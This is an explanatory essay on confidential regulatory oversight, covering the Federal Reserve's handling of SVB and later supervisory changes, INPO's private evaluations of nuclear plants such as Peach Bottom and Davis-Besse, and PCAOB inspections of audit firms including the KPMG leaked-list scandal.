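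The Federal Reserve OIG (2023), the central bank's inspector general, concluded that examiners should have closely examined how rising rates would affect SVB's securities. The law firm Davis Polk gives this report more weight than the April report, which it describes as essentially a self-assessment that supervisory staff wrote under extreme time pressure. But both reports conclude that supervisors could have done more with the information they had. The problem at SVB was mainly that supervisors did not act on evidence, whereas the problem with JPMorgan's derivatives loss was partly that they did not get it.

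### Did secrecy contribute?

Outsiders learned of the findings only after the failure. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, described the main ones to the Senate Banking Committee on 28 March 2023. The full list followed on 28 April, when the Federal Reserve (2023) published its review with more than two dozen confidential documents, which regulators do not typically release (Insurance Journal, 2023).

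Publishing the ratings earlier would have misled depositors for most of the period, because until August 2022 SVB was rated as a well-run bank with strong liquidity. Publishing the individual findings would have been more useful. Examiners made six criticisms of the bank's liquidity in November 2021 and three urgent ones of its board, internal audit and risk management in May 2022, which would have given readers good reason to ask questions.

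Publication might also have changed how managers behaved. The Federal Reserve found that SVB's board often treated supervisory findings as a compliance exercise and that senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns. The findings did not affect the share price because they were private. Publishing them would probably have moved it and so given managers a personal reason to fix the problems.

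Some of the danger was public anyway. SVB's accounts for 2022 showed about $15 billion of unrealised losses on securities it planned to hold until they matured, nearly as much as its shareholders' equity. Few depositors acted on this until March 2023, so they may well have paid no more attention to published supervisory findings.

Secrecy also protected the supervisors from criticism. Officials in Washington who oversee the regional Reserve Banks rated San Francisco's supervision of large banks "Strong" for 2022 and praised the SVB team in particular. They could see the findings but shared many of the assumptions behind SVB's ratings. An outside analyst who knew of the 31 open findings might have asked why the bank still had satisfactory scores for liquidity and capital.

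Secrecy did not cause SVB's losses, and it was probably not the main reason supervisors were slow, since the internal reasons given in the review are enough to explain the delay. But it probably removed one source of pressure on both the bank and its examiners. We can't tell from one failure how much that pressure would have achieved, and publishing the findings earlier could just have started the run sooner, perhaps when the losses were smaller.

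The system is also hard to judge from outside. When a bank failure causes a large enough loss to the insurance fund, the law requires an inspector general to review it, and the results normally become public. The public hardly ever reads about banks that examiners saved, so outsiders cannot work out how often private findings prevent a failure.

### Runs, candour and published stress tests

The main argument for secrecy is that bad news can destroy a bank that would otherwise survive. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100. Its loans and securities will repay $105 if it keeps them, but a quick sale raises only 80 cents for each dollar they would repay. If depositors withdraw $20, the bank must sell assets that would have repaid $25. It has $80 left for the remaining $80 of deposits, so everyone gets their money. If they withdraw $30, it must sell assets that would have repaid $37.50, leaving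 $67.50 to cover $70. The remaining depositors lose money, so a depositor who expects withdrawals above $20 should withdraw too, even if she thinks the bank is sound.

A published criticism could push withdrawals past that point. Insured depositors have little reason to run, but most of SVB's deposits were uninsured. SVB failed even though the examiners' findings were secret, because its own announcement of 8 March alarmed customers.

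Stress tests are a partial check on the argument for secrecy, because regulators publish the results. In a stress test, a regulator estimates how much a bank would lose in an imagined recession and whether it would have enough capital left. In May 2009, during the financial crisis, American regulators named the ten of the 19 largest bank holding companies that needed more capital, about $75 billion in all, and no run followed.

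*The Information Value of the Stress Test* (Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, 2014) found that investors had largely worked out which banks would fall short, but not by how much. Shares fell more at banks whose gaps were larger than investors had expected. *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner, 2017) found that later results also moved prices and trading, and revealed more about riskier banks. Publishing results can therefore give investors useful information without starting a panic.

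But the 2009 results came with a government promise to supply capital to any of the banks that could not raise it privately, so depositors who read that a bank was short of capital also knew that the government would provide it if investors did not. The results also covered many banks and came out on a date announced in advance, whereas a letter criticising one bank could appear without warning. Goldstein and Sapra (2014), in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results Be Disclosed?*, describe further drawbacks of disclosure, such as that banks may make choices that help them pass the test instead of better ones, and that traders who have a published result may do less research of their own.

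Published stress test results can also be falsely reassuring. Ireland's two largest banks passed a European stress test in July 2010, and by November the Irish state needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. SVB would not have faced its first Federal Reserve stress test until 2024. The main scenario for 2022 combined a recession with very low interest rates, so it would not have tested for the danger from rising rates.

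The candour argument is harder to test. Stress tests use data that banks must submit on standard forms, so they are weak evidence of whether a manager would speak less freely to an examiner whose notes might become public. The court in 1992 relied on judicial common sense, as did the judges in *Wagstaff*, who reached the opposite view about public hearings. Candour seems a good reason to keep conversations private, but a weaker reason to hide a problem that examiners found and the bank has left unfixed for years, because the examiners already have the facts.

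### Britain's skilled persons

British regulators can also order a report on a particular question about a financial firm. Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 gives this power to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority. A "skilled person", often an accounting or consulting firm, writes the report. The audited firm usually hires this expert with the regulator's approval, but the regulator may appoint the expert itself. The audited firm pays in both cases.

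The expert reports to the regulator, and anyone who has provided services to the firm on the matter under review must give the expert reasonable help. The regulator gets specialists it could not afford to employ permanently, and the firm cannot argue that the regulator lacks the staff to understand its systems. However, an expert who will need consulting work next year may hesitate to offend a large bank. This problem is smaller when the regulator appoints the expert directly, though the expert may still hope for later business from the bank.

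The reports normally stay private. In 2014 the FCA ordered a review of how Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses, and Promontory, a consultancy, delivered its report in 2016. The FCA published summaries but not the full report, and said the law restricted what it could release without consent. A parliamentary committee obtained a copy and published it in February 2018. By then, customers who believed the bank had mistreated them had waited more than a year to read the evidence.

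A skilled person is most useful when the regulator already knows what to ask. At SVB, the new supervisory team needed months to understand the bank. A specialist report on its interest-rate risk in early 2022 could have shortened that time, but it would not have made supervisors less reluctant to downgrade the bank.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

American regulators have since drawn a different lesson from SVB than the one in the 2023 review. In his covering letter to that review, Barr wanted to improve the "speed, force, and agility of supervision" (Federal Reserve, 2023). His successor, Michelle Bowman, argues that examiners made too many findings about the wrong things. Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) had already made a similar case, comparing supervision to management consulting.

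In November 2025 the Federal Reserve published instructions for examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on procedures and paperwork. It had also planned to cut its Washington supervision staff by about 30% by the end of 2026. In November 2025 it also changed its ratings for large holding companies, so that a firm with one rating of "Deficient-1" could still count as well managed. SVB's holding company had only one such rating, for governance, so it would have counted as well managed under the new rule.

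The federal agencies next proposed reshaping the CAMELS rating system, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Ready or not, bank examination is changing for good*. Banks wanted tighter limits on downgrades and possibly an end to management ratings, according to Law360's *Banking Industry Pushes For Lighter Load On 'Camels'*. Regulators announced the final changes on 4 December 2026. Hill (2026), in *Feds Revamp Bank Ratings To Focus On 'Material' Risks*, described them as part of a move away from nonfinancial considerations.

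Bowman said in October 2026 that none of the 54 findings issued to SVB from 2019 onwards addressed its core interest-rate and liquidity risks, as The Ritz Herald's *Fed’s Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons* reports. The 2023 list of findings contradicts her literal claim, because it includes six on liquidity and one on interest rates. A narrower version of her claim is better supported, because those seven findings criticised plans, limits and models, and the Federal Reserve confirms that the 2021 liquidity examination looked at the bank's practices separately from how much cash it could raise.

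SVB's worst ratings before it failed were for management and governance, while its ratings for capital and market risk stayed satisfactory to the end. A rating system that gives less weight to management may lose the one measure that gave some warning.

The Federal Reserve has hired Starling Trust Sciences, a consultancy, to study the failure again. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* calls the first review expedited and limited in scope. Senators, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), questioned the consultancy's ties to Randal Quarles, who led supervision when the Federal Reserve loosened its rules in 2019. The new review seems to depend on voluntary cooperation. Several of SVB's independent directors have spoken to the reviewers, while several former Federal Reserve employees have refused, according to American Banker's *Fed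 SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*. This could bias the review towards the bank's version of events.

Starling's preliminary findings have already had an effect. According to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026), Bowman announced that five regions, each with one accountable leader, would replace the twelve Reserve Bank districts for supervision. She cited concerns about blurred responsibility and committees that delayed decisions. The new structure at least addresses a problem that both reviews identified.

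Regulators have also proposed loosening the secrecy rules, mainly for banks' business partners. The FDIC published its proposal on 30 June 2026 and the OCC followed on 5 August, with comments on both due by 5 October, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026). Banks could share supervisory information with affiliates, service providers and possible merger partners under confidentiality agreements, without asking first. The public still could not see it, according to Mondaq's *OCC Follows FDIC In Proposing More Practical Rules*. A company considering buying a bank could therefore read findings that remained closed to the bank's depositors. Senator Bill Hagerty has also urged regulators to let banks show such information to members of Congress in confidence, according to Mondaq's *FDIC Moves To Modernize Confidential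 Information Disclosure Rules* (2026). That would open supervisors to outside criticism without alarming depositors.

Regulators have tightened how they handle banks' confidential information. In April 2025 the OCC disclosed that intruders had been reading its officials' email, and Bloomberg reported that some large banks stopped sending it certain information electronically. In July 2026 the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC agreed to review highly sensitive documents at the bank where appropriate, instead of copying them to government systems, and to report serious data breaches to affected banks within 72 hours (*Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information*, 2026). The agencies say they will have access to the documents at all times during an examination. But an examiner who wants to check a document again a year later may have to ask the bank for it, and will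 need a way to verify that it hasn't changed.

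## Nuclear power: confidential inspections by the industry's own body

Two bodies inspect American nuclear plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, checks that plants follow its rules. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit run by the companies that operate the plants, judges how well the plants are run and keeps its findings private. The chief executives of nuclear companies discuss one another's INPO results, whereas a bank's competitors never see its examination results.

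The companies founded INPO in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. They wanted to prevent another accident and head off tighter federal regulation, according to Ideastream Public Media (2002). The NRC considered regulating how plants were managed. It commissioned studies in 1982, as Understanding Society's *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022) recounts, but nobody could produce the measurable standard officials wanted, and the industry resisted intrusive inspections of its managers. By the mid-1980s the NRC was deferring to INPO instead.

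INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. All 22 companies licensed to run or build a commercial plant in the United States are members. Their chief executives dominate INPO's board, and their dues pay for most of its budget of about $110 million. Members also lend it staff for 18 to 24 months at a time, and INPO expected to borrow about 650 more people for short assignments in 2025.

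### How an evaluation works

INPO visits each plant about every two years. A full review takes a team of roughly 18 to 25 people, including staff from other companies' plants, and a smaller team visits between full reviews. The team studies the plant's data before arriving. On site, its members talk to staff, watch people work and see how operators handle a simulated emergency. They compare what they find with INPO's standards, which often go beyond federal rules.

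Some evaluators' notes from the mid-1980s are public because the president of Philadelphia Electric sent them to the NRC (Austin, 1988). In December 1985, an evaluator at the company's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania began with the standard that managers should monitor and improve work at the plant. He found that they were too seldom involved in daily work, listed the problems this had allowed, and recommended that they observe operations and maintenance more often. An NRC inspector would have had trouble citing this as a violation, because no rule specified how often managers should observe work.

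The team gives the plant a score from 1 (best) to 5 and presents its results to the company's chief executive. Some of the frankest criticism stays out of the written report. In January 1985 INPO gave Philadelphia Electric's chief executive a note of "subjective" comments, separate from the official report. INPO wrote, among other things, that managers would not confront poor work and that plant managers expected head office to overrule them if they did.

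The chief executives meet several times a year and must attend the meeting on plant evaluations. Those whose plants did poorly have to explain to the others what went wrong and what they will do about it, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told the magazine that he always knew what was happening at his company's two reactors but knew less about its coal plants.

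A poor evaluation can also raise a company's insurance premiums, because INPO sends its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer that the companies own collectively. If a company will not fix a serious problem, INPO's chief executive can raise it with the company's chief executive, then with its board, and as a last resort INPO can suspend the company's membership. INPO has no legal power to demand evidence, so companies give it access voluntarily. Even so, the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" in E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*.

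INPO argues that keeping its reports secret encourages plant staff to speak candidly to its teams, which learn a great deal from these conversations. Members may not pass the reports to outsiders and are supposed to keep them out of lawsuits.

### What the regulator may read

The NRC and INPO have a written agreement. The NRC receives selected general documents and can use some of INPO's data on equipment and events. Its staff may watch an INPO evaluation if the company concerned agrees.

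The NRC can also read INPO's evaluations of individual plants. In 1991, GAO investigated whether the NRC was using these evaluations in place of its own inspections. It found no evidence of this, and reported that the NRC did not routinely base regulatory action or licensing decisions on them. But the NRC had sometimes decided not to send plants a safety notice because INPO had already warned them. This saved effort and probably made little difference to the plants, but NRC notices are public and INPO's warnings generally are not, so the public could miss a warning that the industry had received.

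When INPO's staff find something that a company must report to the NRC, they tell the company's managers first. If INPO learns that a company has broken a federal rule and not reported it, the agreement commits INPO to making sure the NRC is told. The agreement therefore keeps criticism of poor management more confidential than evidence of a violation. Disclosure still depends on INPO's staff recognising violations and being willing to report a member company.

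### The lawsuits over confidential reports

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records held by a federal agency, so a report that INPO gave the NRC could become public. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, asked the NRC for INPO's reports on the safety and reliability of nuclear plants. The NRC refused under Exemption 4 of the Act, which covers "confidential" commercial information.

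The Act doesn't define "confidential". Public Citizen's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* explains that for decades courts had treated information as confidential if its release was likely either to cause substantial harm to the competitive position of the firm that supplied it, or to make it harder for the government to get necessary information in future. To withhold a document, an agency had to show that one of these harms was likely.

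In August 1992 the full federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the NRC, seven to four. Judge Buckley's majority opinion kept the old test for information that the government compels firms to supply, but set a simpler rule for information that firms give voluntarily. Such information is confidential if the firm would not customarily release it to the public, and nobody has to prove that release would do harm.

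The majority reasoned that the government needs continued cooperation to get voluntary information. INPO had compiled the reports from candid comments by plant employees, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992). If the NRC had to publish the reports, INPO could stop sending them or write them more cautiously. The NRC would then know less, and the public would get only the first set of reports. The court also held that a firm has its own interest in keeping such material private.

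Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who later joined the Supreme Court, wrote the dissent and would have kept the old test for voluntary information too. Under the new rule, what the public may see depends on the firm's own habits, and judges don't ask whether those habits are reasonable or whether publication would hurt anyone. This objection is serious because a firm that has always hidden its safety problems can most easily show that it customarily withholds such information.

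The NRC's legal powers weaken the majority's argument. The NRC licenses the plants and can order their owners to supply information, so it did not depend on goodwill alone. An order would probably have produced the facts of an equipment failure, but would have been much less likely to produce an operator's opinion of his supervisor. The argument from cooperation is therefore stronger for opinions than for facts, yet the court's rule for voluntary information covers both. The rule also gives a regulator that wants to avoid embarrassment a reason to accept information given voluntarily when it could have demanded it.

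The Supreme Court went further in 2019, in a case that began when Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the government how much individual shops received in food stamps. The justices voted six to three to drop the requirement to show substantial competitive harm, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Commercial information now counts as confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether the assurance is always necessary.

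This changed little for INPO, whose voluntary reports already had strong protection. It matters more for regulators with compelled access, because a firm that must hand over a document can now get similar protection for it. The Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) suggests that firms may become more willing to supply information as a result. If so, regulators have less reason to rely on voluntary arrangements. Justice Breyer, joined by Justices Ginsburg and Sotomayor, objected that dropping the harm requirement ran against the Act's general purpose of broad disclosure, according to Fenster's *Court gives broad meaning to "confidential" in FOIA exemption*.

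### Peach Bottom: an early warning and a late shutdown

INPO's supporters can cite Peach Bottom, where its president, Zack Pate, spent years pressing Philadelphia Electric's leaders to improve the plant. He set out the history in a private letter to a committee of the company's board, and Austin later forwarded the letter to the NRC. The table combines Pate's dates with the NRC's.

| Date | INPO | NRC |
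|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | Finds declining performance and warns the chief executive | |
| January 1986 | Tells the chief executive that standards are unacceptably low and gives the plant the worst score, 5 | |
| April 1986 | Pate meets the chief executive privately after an error with the control rods | |
| June 1986 | | Criticises the plant's management and asks to meet the chief executive |
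| November 1986 | Improves the score to 4 | Its chairman meets the chief executive privately |
| 24 March 1987 | | Learns that operators have been sleeping on duty |
| 31 March 1987 | | Orders the plant to shut down |
| 28 August 1987 | Briefs a committee of the board | |
| 11 January 1988 | Sends the committee a long letter and asks for copies to go to the NRC and the insurer | |

INPO gave the first warning in this record, but the NRC was the first to compel action. INPO did not brief the directors until five months after the shutdown, and then at their request. Pate wrote the chronology from INPO's side, so it may leave out earlier criticism by the NRC. Austin's covering letter mentions NRC actions that had already led to an improvement plan in 1985.

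The NRC acted on a tip from six engineers whom the company had hired from General Electric in late 1986. The company had put one on each shift to make the operators more professional. The engineers complained to managers about what they saw, and when that had no effect, they told the NRC. Investigators confirmed that operators had at times slept or left the control room area unattended, according to *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988). One reactor was already closed for refuelling, and the NRC then gave the company 36 hours to shut the other, according to the agency's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987).

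INPO's teams had seen weak supervision and poor standards, but they apparently did not know how bad the night shifts were. Operators are unlikely to fall asleep in front of a visiting inspector. The six engineers were there week after week, and they could take their concerns elsewhere when managers ignored them. Pate, however, thought that the operators' resentment of these outsiders had probably made their behaviour worse. He advised the board to cut back the layers of independent checkers that the company was adding, because they weakened the authority of ordinary managers. He may have been right about how to run the plant, but without six people from outside the chain of command, the NRC would not have received this report when it did.

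The company could also decide how much INPO saw. In December 1987 INPO asked for the files of the company's internal investigation, and the company refused. Pate called the chief operating officer and, after a long argument, won permission for one INPO manager to read the files at headquarters. The manager found about seven inches of interview notes and no written conclusions. One or more witnesses had described a time when everyone in the control room was asleep, and other times when operators played video games or had rubber-band fights. Pate concluded that conditions had been worse than the company had told INPO.

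Pate's pressure on the board probably helped. In September 1987 the chief operating officer still told him that the trouble was confined to the plant. By late January 1988 Austin wrote that senior management accepted full responsibility, and the company was looking for an outsider to lead its nuclear business. But in the meantime the NRC, which controlled whether the plant could reopen, had publicly rejected the company's explanation, so the change was not due to INPO alone.

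The earlier private warnings did not change the company's behaviour in time. NEIL had a right to the evaluations from November 1984, but whatever it did with them was not enough either. The NRC did not vote to let the plant restart until April 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported that the shutdown had by then cost the company about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine.

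### Davis-Besse: corrosion that both inspectors missed

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the reaction. According to an NRC fact sheet, water had leaked through cracks in metal tubes that pass through the lid, then evaporated and left acid that corroded the steel. The lid helps hold the cooling water in, so a hole right through it could have caused a serious accident.

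There had been plenty of signs, including filters clogged with boric acid and fine particles of corroded metal, and acid built up on the fins of air coolers, according to Argonne National Laboratory's summary of an NRC task force's findings. The task force concluded that the damage was preventable. According to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, an Energy Department summary, it blamed the NRC, the plant's owner and the industry for failing to follow up what they knew from other plants, and the NRC for not putting together the information it had. Similar corrosion had occurred only twice before, both times in 1987, which may help explain why people were slow to suspect it.

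INPO's part is harder to judge because its earlier evaluations of the plant are private. Its teams may have overlooked the acid, noticed it and accepted the owner's explanation, or given a warning that the owner ignored. Each possibility would need a different fix. Outsiders can read the NRC task force's criticism of its own agency, but they have nothing comparable for INPO.

The public learned what INPO concluded afterwards because someone leaked its confidential report to the New York Times in November 2002. INPO had told other companies that the root cause was putting production ahead of safety, and that this might be a wider problem in the industry. The public had an obvious interest in knowing that the problem might be wider. In 2003 INPO began special visits to look for leaks and corrosion in reactors of this type.

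The leak is also a small test of the majority's prediction in *Critical Mass*. Neither the leak nor the release of Pate's letter ended the arrangement, since every nuclear operator still belongs to INPO. But an occasional leak may discourage frank speech less than a rule making all reports public would.

### Why competitors might police one another

INPO's influence depends on companies caring about plants they don't own. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* presents the improvement in nuclear safety after Three Mile Island as a success for self-regulation within a community of firms. The firms are hostages because an accident at one plant would make the public fear every reactor, and the government might restrict all plants, including the good ones.

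An invented example shows the strength and limits of this motive. Suppose a repair costs $100 million and lowers the chance of an accident at one plant by one percentage point. An accident would cost the plant's owner $4 billion and each of 21 other companies $1 billion. The repair is worth only $40 million to the owner, so the owner would rather not make it. It is worth $10 million to each of the other companies, or $210 million in total. All of them want the repair made, but none would gain enough to pay for it alone. They need a body that can find the problem and make refusing the repair cost the owner the equivalent of at least $60 million, through higher premiums, embarrassment or the threat of losing membership.

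The result changes if the other companies compete with the owner. Suppose an accident would also bring each of them $1.5 billion in business from the owner's former customers. Each would then gain a net $500 million from the accident and have no financial reason to prevent it. Shared reputation therefore gives companies the most reason to prevent each other's accidents when customers and regulators blame the whole industry and rivals gain little from one firm's failure. Nuclear companies were well placed for this because many sold electricity in separate territories. INPO acknowledges that some now compete, but says plant operators still value sharing what they learn.

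Peer inspection also works only if the members are few enough to know one another and use similar enough technology to recognise bad practice. A poor performer must be unable to leave for a more lenient inspector. Competing inspectors could win business by being easier on plants, although Devanney, a critic of INPO, may well be right that it is a monopoly controlled by the big utilities and has no reason to keep its costs down. Finally, an outside authority must be able to step in when peer pressure fails, as the NRC did with its order at Peach Bottom.

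INPO's effect is difficult to measure. INPO reports that the typical American plant can now produce more than 93% of its maximum output, and that radiation doses and industrial accidents are near record lows. It has probably contributed to these results, since it found real weaknesses at Peach Bottom well before the shutdown. But the NRC's rules and the plants' equipment changed over the same decades, and every American operator belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with.

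Companies police one another because they fear that one bad plant could damage every company's reputation. A published report about a bad plant could do the same, so companies may sincerely want the plant repaired but also want nobody outside the industry to hear about it.

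## Inspecting accounting firms: criticism that becomes public if it is not repaired

An American accounting firm can keep criticism of its quality controls private only if it fixes the problem within a year. Congress made this rule in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The Act also created the PCAOB, which inspects firms that audit listed companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets, appoints the PCAOB's board and oversees its work.

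The firms under inspection are auditors themselves. If KPMG has approved a bank's accounts, the PCAOB checks whether KPMG gathered enough evidence to justify the approval. An audit can fail this test even if the bank's accounts were correct.

### How an inspection works

The PCAOB annually inspects each firm that regularly audits more than 100 listed companies, and inspects other firms at least every three years, according to its *Inspection Procedures*. The firms inspected annually include Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), known as the Big Four, whose clients account for about 80% of the value of American listed companies.

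Inspectors look at the whole firm, including its leadership, its training and how it pays its partners. They also review individual audits, typically 50 to 60 a year at each of the Big Four, according to National Law Review's *What Directors Should be Asking About the Audit and the Auditors Now*. They pick these audits by risk, so they are more likely to review the audit of a company that has just made a complicated acquisition. This should find more faults than a random sample would, but it makes the share of faulty audits a poor guide to the rest of the firm's work.

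For each audit, inspectors read parts of the working papers, where the auditors recorded their evidence and reasoning, and question the people who did the work. They tell the firm in writing about suspected faults and consider its replies. The firm has 30 days to challenge a draft of the report. Once the report is final, the firm has another 30 days to ask the SEC for a review before publication. All these exchanges are private by law.

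The PCAOB publishes Part I of the report, which describes, without naming the companies, the audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion. Part II contains criticisms of the firm's quality controls, such as the training, supervision and internal checks that should prevent bad audits. Under section 104(g)(2) of the Act, the PCAOB may not publish a criticism in Part II if the firm deals with it to the PCAOB's satisfaction within 12 months of the report. The public version of the PCAOB's *2025 inspection report on Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) carries a notice that parts are missing because of this section and another. Readers therefore know that material is missing, but they cannot tell how serious it is.

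After the 12 months, PCAOB staff assess the repairs. According to PCAOB guidance, they consider, for example, how the firm designed its new training and when it put its changes into effect. If the PCAOB is not satisfied, the firm can ask the SEC for another private review. Unless the SEC objects, the PCAOB then publishes the criticism.

### Deloitte misses the deadline

PCAOB inspectors visited 18 of Deloitte's American offices between March and November 2007. The PCAOB dated its report 19 May 2008, according to Going Concern's *PCAOB Publishes Part II of Deloitte's 2008 Inspection Report*, so Deloitte had a year, until May 2009, to repair its quality controls. In October 2011 the PCAOB released nine more pages of the report, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. The PCAOB had published this kind of criticism about smaller firms before, but never about a large one.

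The inspectors' main complaint was that Deloitte's auditors relied too much on the companies they audited. In too many cases, the support for an important part of an audit "consisted of management's views". Some auditors accepted managers' forecasts that conflicted with past results, without enough evidence. The PCAOB suggested that the firm's culture might tolerate this. It also had concerns about Deloitte's systems for keeping its auditors independent, according to Treasury & Risk's *PCAOB Faults Deloitte on Audits* (2011).

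By then the inspection was almost four years old. The PCAOB had spent some of that time judging the repairs. An SEC review may have taken up more, but such reviews are private, so outsiders would not know. In its *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms*, the PCAOB warned that publication was not a judgment on how Deloitte compared with other firms, or on anything it had done after the 12 months. Deloitte's chief executive, Joe Echevarria, said he had complete confidence in its audits but that there would always be room to improve. An investor in 2011 could conclude that Deloitte had been slow in 2008 and 2009 to fix its problems, but could learn little about its current audits.

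### What the deadline adds

Publishing a criticism only if the firm fails to repair the fault can give the firm a financial reason to repair it. In an invented example, publication would cost a firm $30 million in lost business, while repairing the fault would cost $20 million and save $5 million in lawsuits. If the criticism stays private whatever the firm does, the repair leaves it $15 million worse off. The same is true if the regulator publishes immediately, unless clients return when they hear of the repair, because the firm loses the $30 million either way. But if a repair prevents publication, the firm spends $20 million to save $35 million.

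The firm might instead try a cosmetic repair, such as a training course that changes nothing. Suppose this costs $2 million and has a 60% chance of satisfying the regulator. The expected cost is $2 million plus 40% of $30 million, or $14 million, slightly less than the $15 million net cost of a real repair. If the chance of success were 50%, the expected cost would be $17 million and the firm would do better to fix the fault. The threat of publication therefore works only if the regulator is reasonably good at telling real repairs from cosmetic ones.

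Conditional publication also gives a firm less reason to prevent a first fault, because the firm expects a private warning and a year to respond. During that year, investors go on relying on its audits.

The public record gives only weak evidence of how firms respond to the threat of publication. More than a decade after the first Deloitte release, the PCAOB criticised the quality controls of Deloitte and Grant Thornton for the fourth year in a row, and it published similar criticism of nine other firms at the same time, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Criticizes Deloitte, Grant Thornton for Quality Control Issues*. The threat had evidently not produced every repair the PCAOB wanted, although the faults may have changed from year to year. Successes are harder to count because the law keeps them private, so an outsider cannot tell a firm that made thorough repairs from one whose repairs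 the PCAOB accepted too easily.

### KPMG and the leaked list

In its 2013 inspections of KPMG, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 46% of the audits it reviewed (23 of 50), up from 34% a year earlier. The SEC described what followed in its order *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019).

KPMG hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected it. He brought confidential PCAOB files on a hard drive, including the list of KPMG audits the PCAOB planned to inspect in 2015. On his first day, in May 2015, his new colleagues asked him over lunch about the PCAOB's plans. Sweet later testified that David Middendorf, a senior partner responsible for audit quality, told him the next day to remember who was paying him.

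The 2015 list came too late for KPMG to rework its files, because the firm had already locked the working papers for all but two of the audits. Staff instead used the list to prepare some audit teams for the inspectors' questions. KPMG also had Sweet give confidential selection criteria to a consultant who was building a model to predict which audits the PCAOB would choose.

In March 2016 Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB inspector angry about missing a promotion, phoned Cynthia Holder, a former colleague who had followed Sweet to KPMG. He read her the names of 13 KPMG clients whose audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. KPMG had already issued its opinions on their accounts, but it was still within the 45 days that professional standards allowed for assembling the final files. Sweet, Holder and others reviewed the working papers for seven banks and suggested to the audit teams how to revise them. To hide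 the purpose of this review, a partner told colleagues that it was routine work on all 35 banks in an existing monitoring programme.

In the 2016 inspections, the PCAOB's inspectors made no comments on how KPMG had tested banks' general allowances for bad loans, although this testing had been a weak point for years. The PCAOB cited two of the audits Sweet had reviewed as examples of especially good work. After learning of the leak, it inspected ten other bank audits as replacements and found faults in the testing of loan allowances in six.

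If each of the seven reworked audits had also had a 60% chance of such a fault, the chance of finding none would have been about 1 in 600 (0.4^7). The comparison is rough because ten audits is a small sample and inspectors who knew about the cheating may have looked harder. But the clean results for the seven banks were clearly weak evidence about KPMG's other bank audits.

A firm that knows the sample can cheat with much less work. In the earlier sampling example, a bad firm had to remove all its serious records to be sure of passing, whereas KPMG only had to improve the files that inspectors were going to read. Even a secret sample is revealed when the regulator asks for the files, so the firm also needs to have locked them by then. KPMG has since required its staff to lock electronic working papers within two business days of issuing an opinion.

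The PCAOB learned of the leak from KPMG. In early 2017 Wada passed on another list, of 47 audits, and Middendorf called it "too good not to use". When Sweet warned a KPMG partner that inspectors might choose her audit, the partner began to suspect that the firm had confidential information. Her concerns reached KPMG's management, which reported the matter to the PCAOB. The decisive report at Peach Bottom also came from people working inside the firm.

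On 17 June 2019 KPMG admitted the facts and agreed to pay $50 million and hire an independent consultant, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The penalty also covered cheating on internal training exams. Some auditors had changed a number in a web link to lower the pass mark, and passed with less than 25% of their answers correct.

The criminal cases against individuals collapsed. A jury convicted Middendorf and Wada of fraud in March 2019, and the court sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex-KPMG Exec* (2023). The law firm King & Spalding explains that fraud law required the stolen list to be "property", and that prosecutors conceded their evidence fell short after an appeals court ruled in another case that similar government information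 was not. A judge later threw out both convictions and those of the four others, who had pleaded guilty. A regulator that relies on a secret sample would be safer with a law that specifically prohibits leaking or using it.

### China and the threat of delisting

The PCAOB also inspects foreign accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States. For years, firms in mainland China and Hong Kong withheld working papers because, they said, Chinese law barred them from sharing them without official approval. Arconic's French staff gave the Grenfell inquiry a similar reason for refusing to testify. American negotiators spent more than a decade seeking an agreement with the Chinese authorities, according to Rappler (2023).

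Congress made the consequences of refusing inspections more severe with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which became law in December 2020. If a foreign government's position prevented the PCAOB from fully inspecting a company's auditor for three years in a row, the SEC had to ban trading in the company's shares on American markets. Congress later cut the period to two years. About 200 companies based in China were at risk of a ban.

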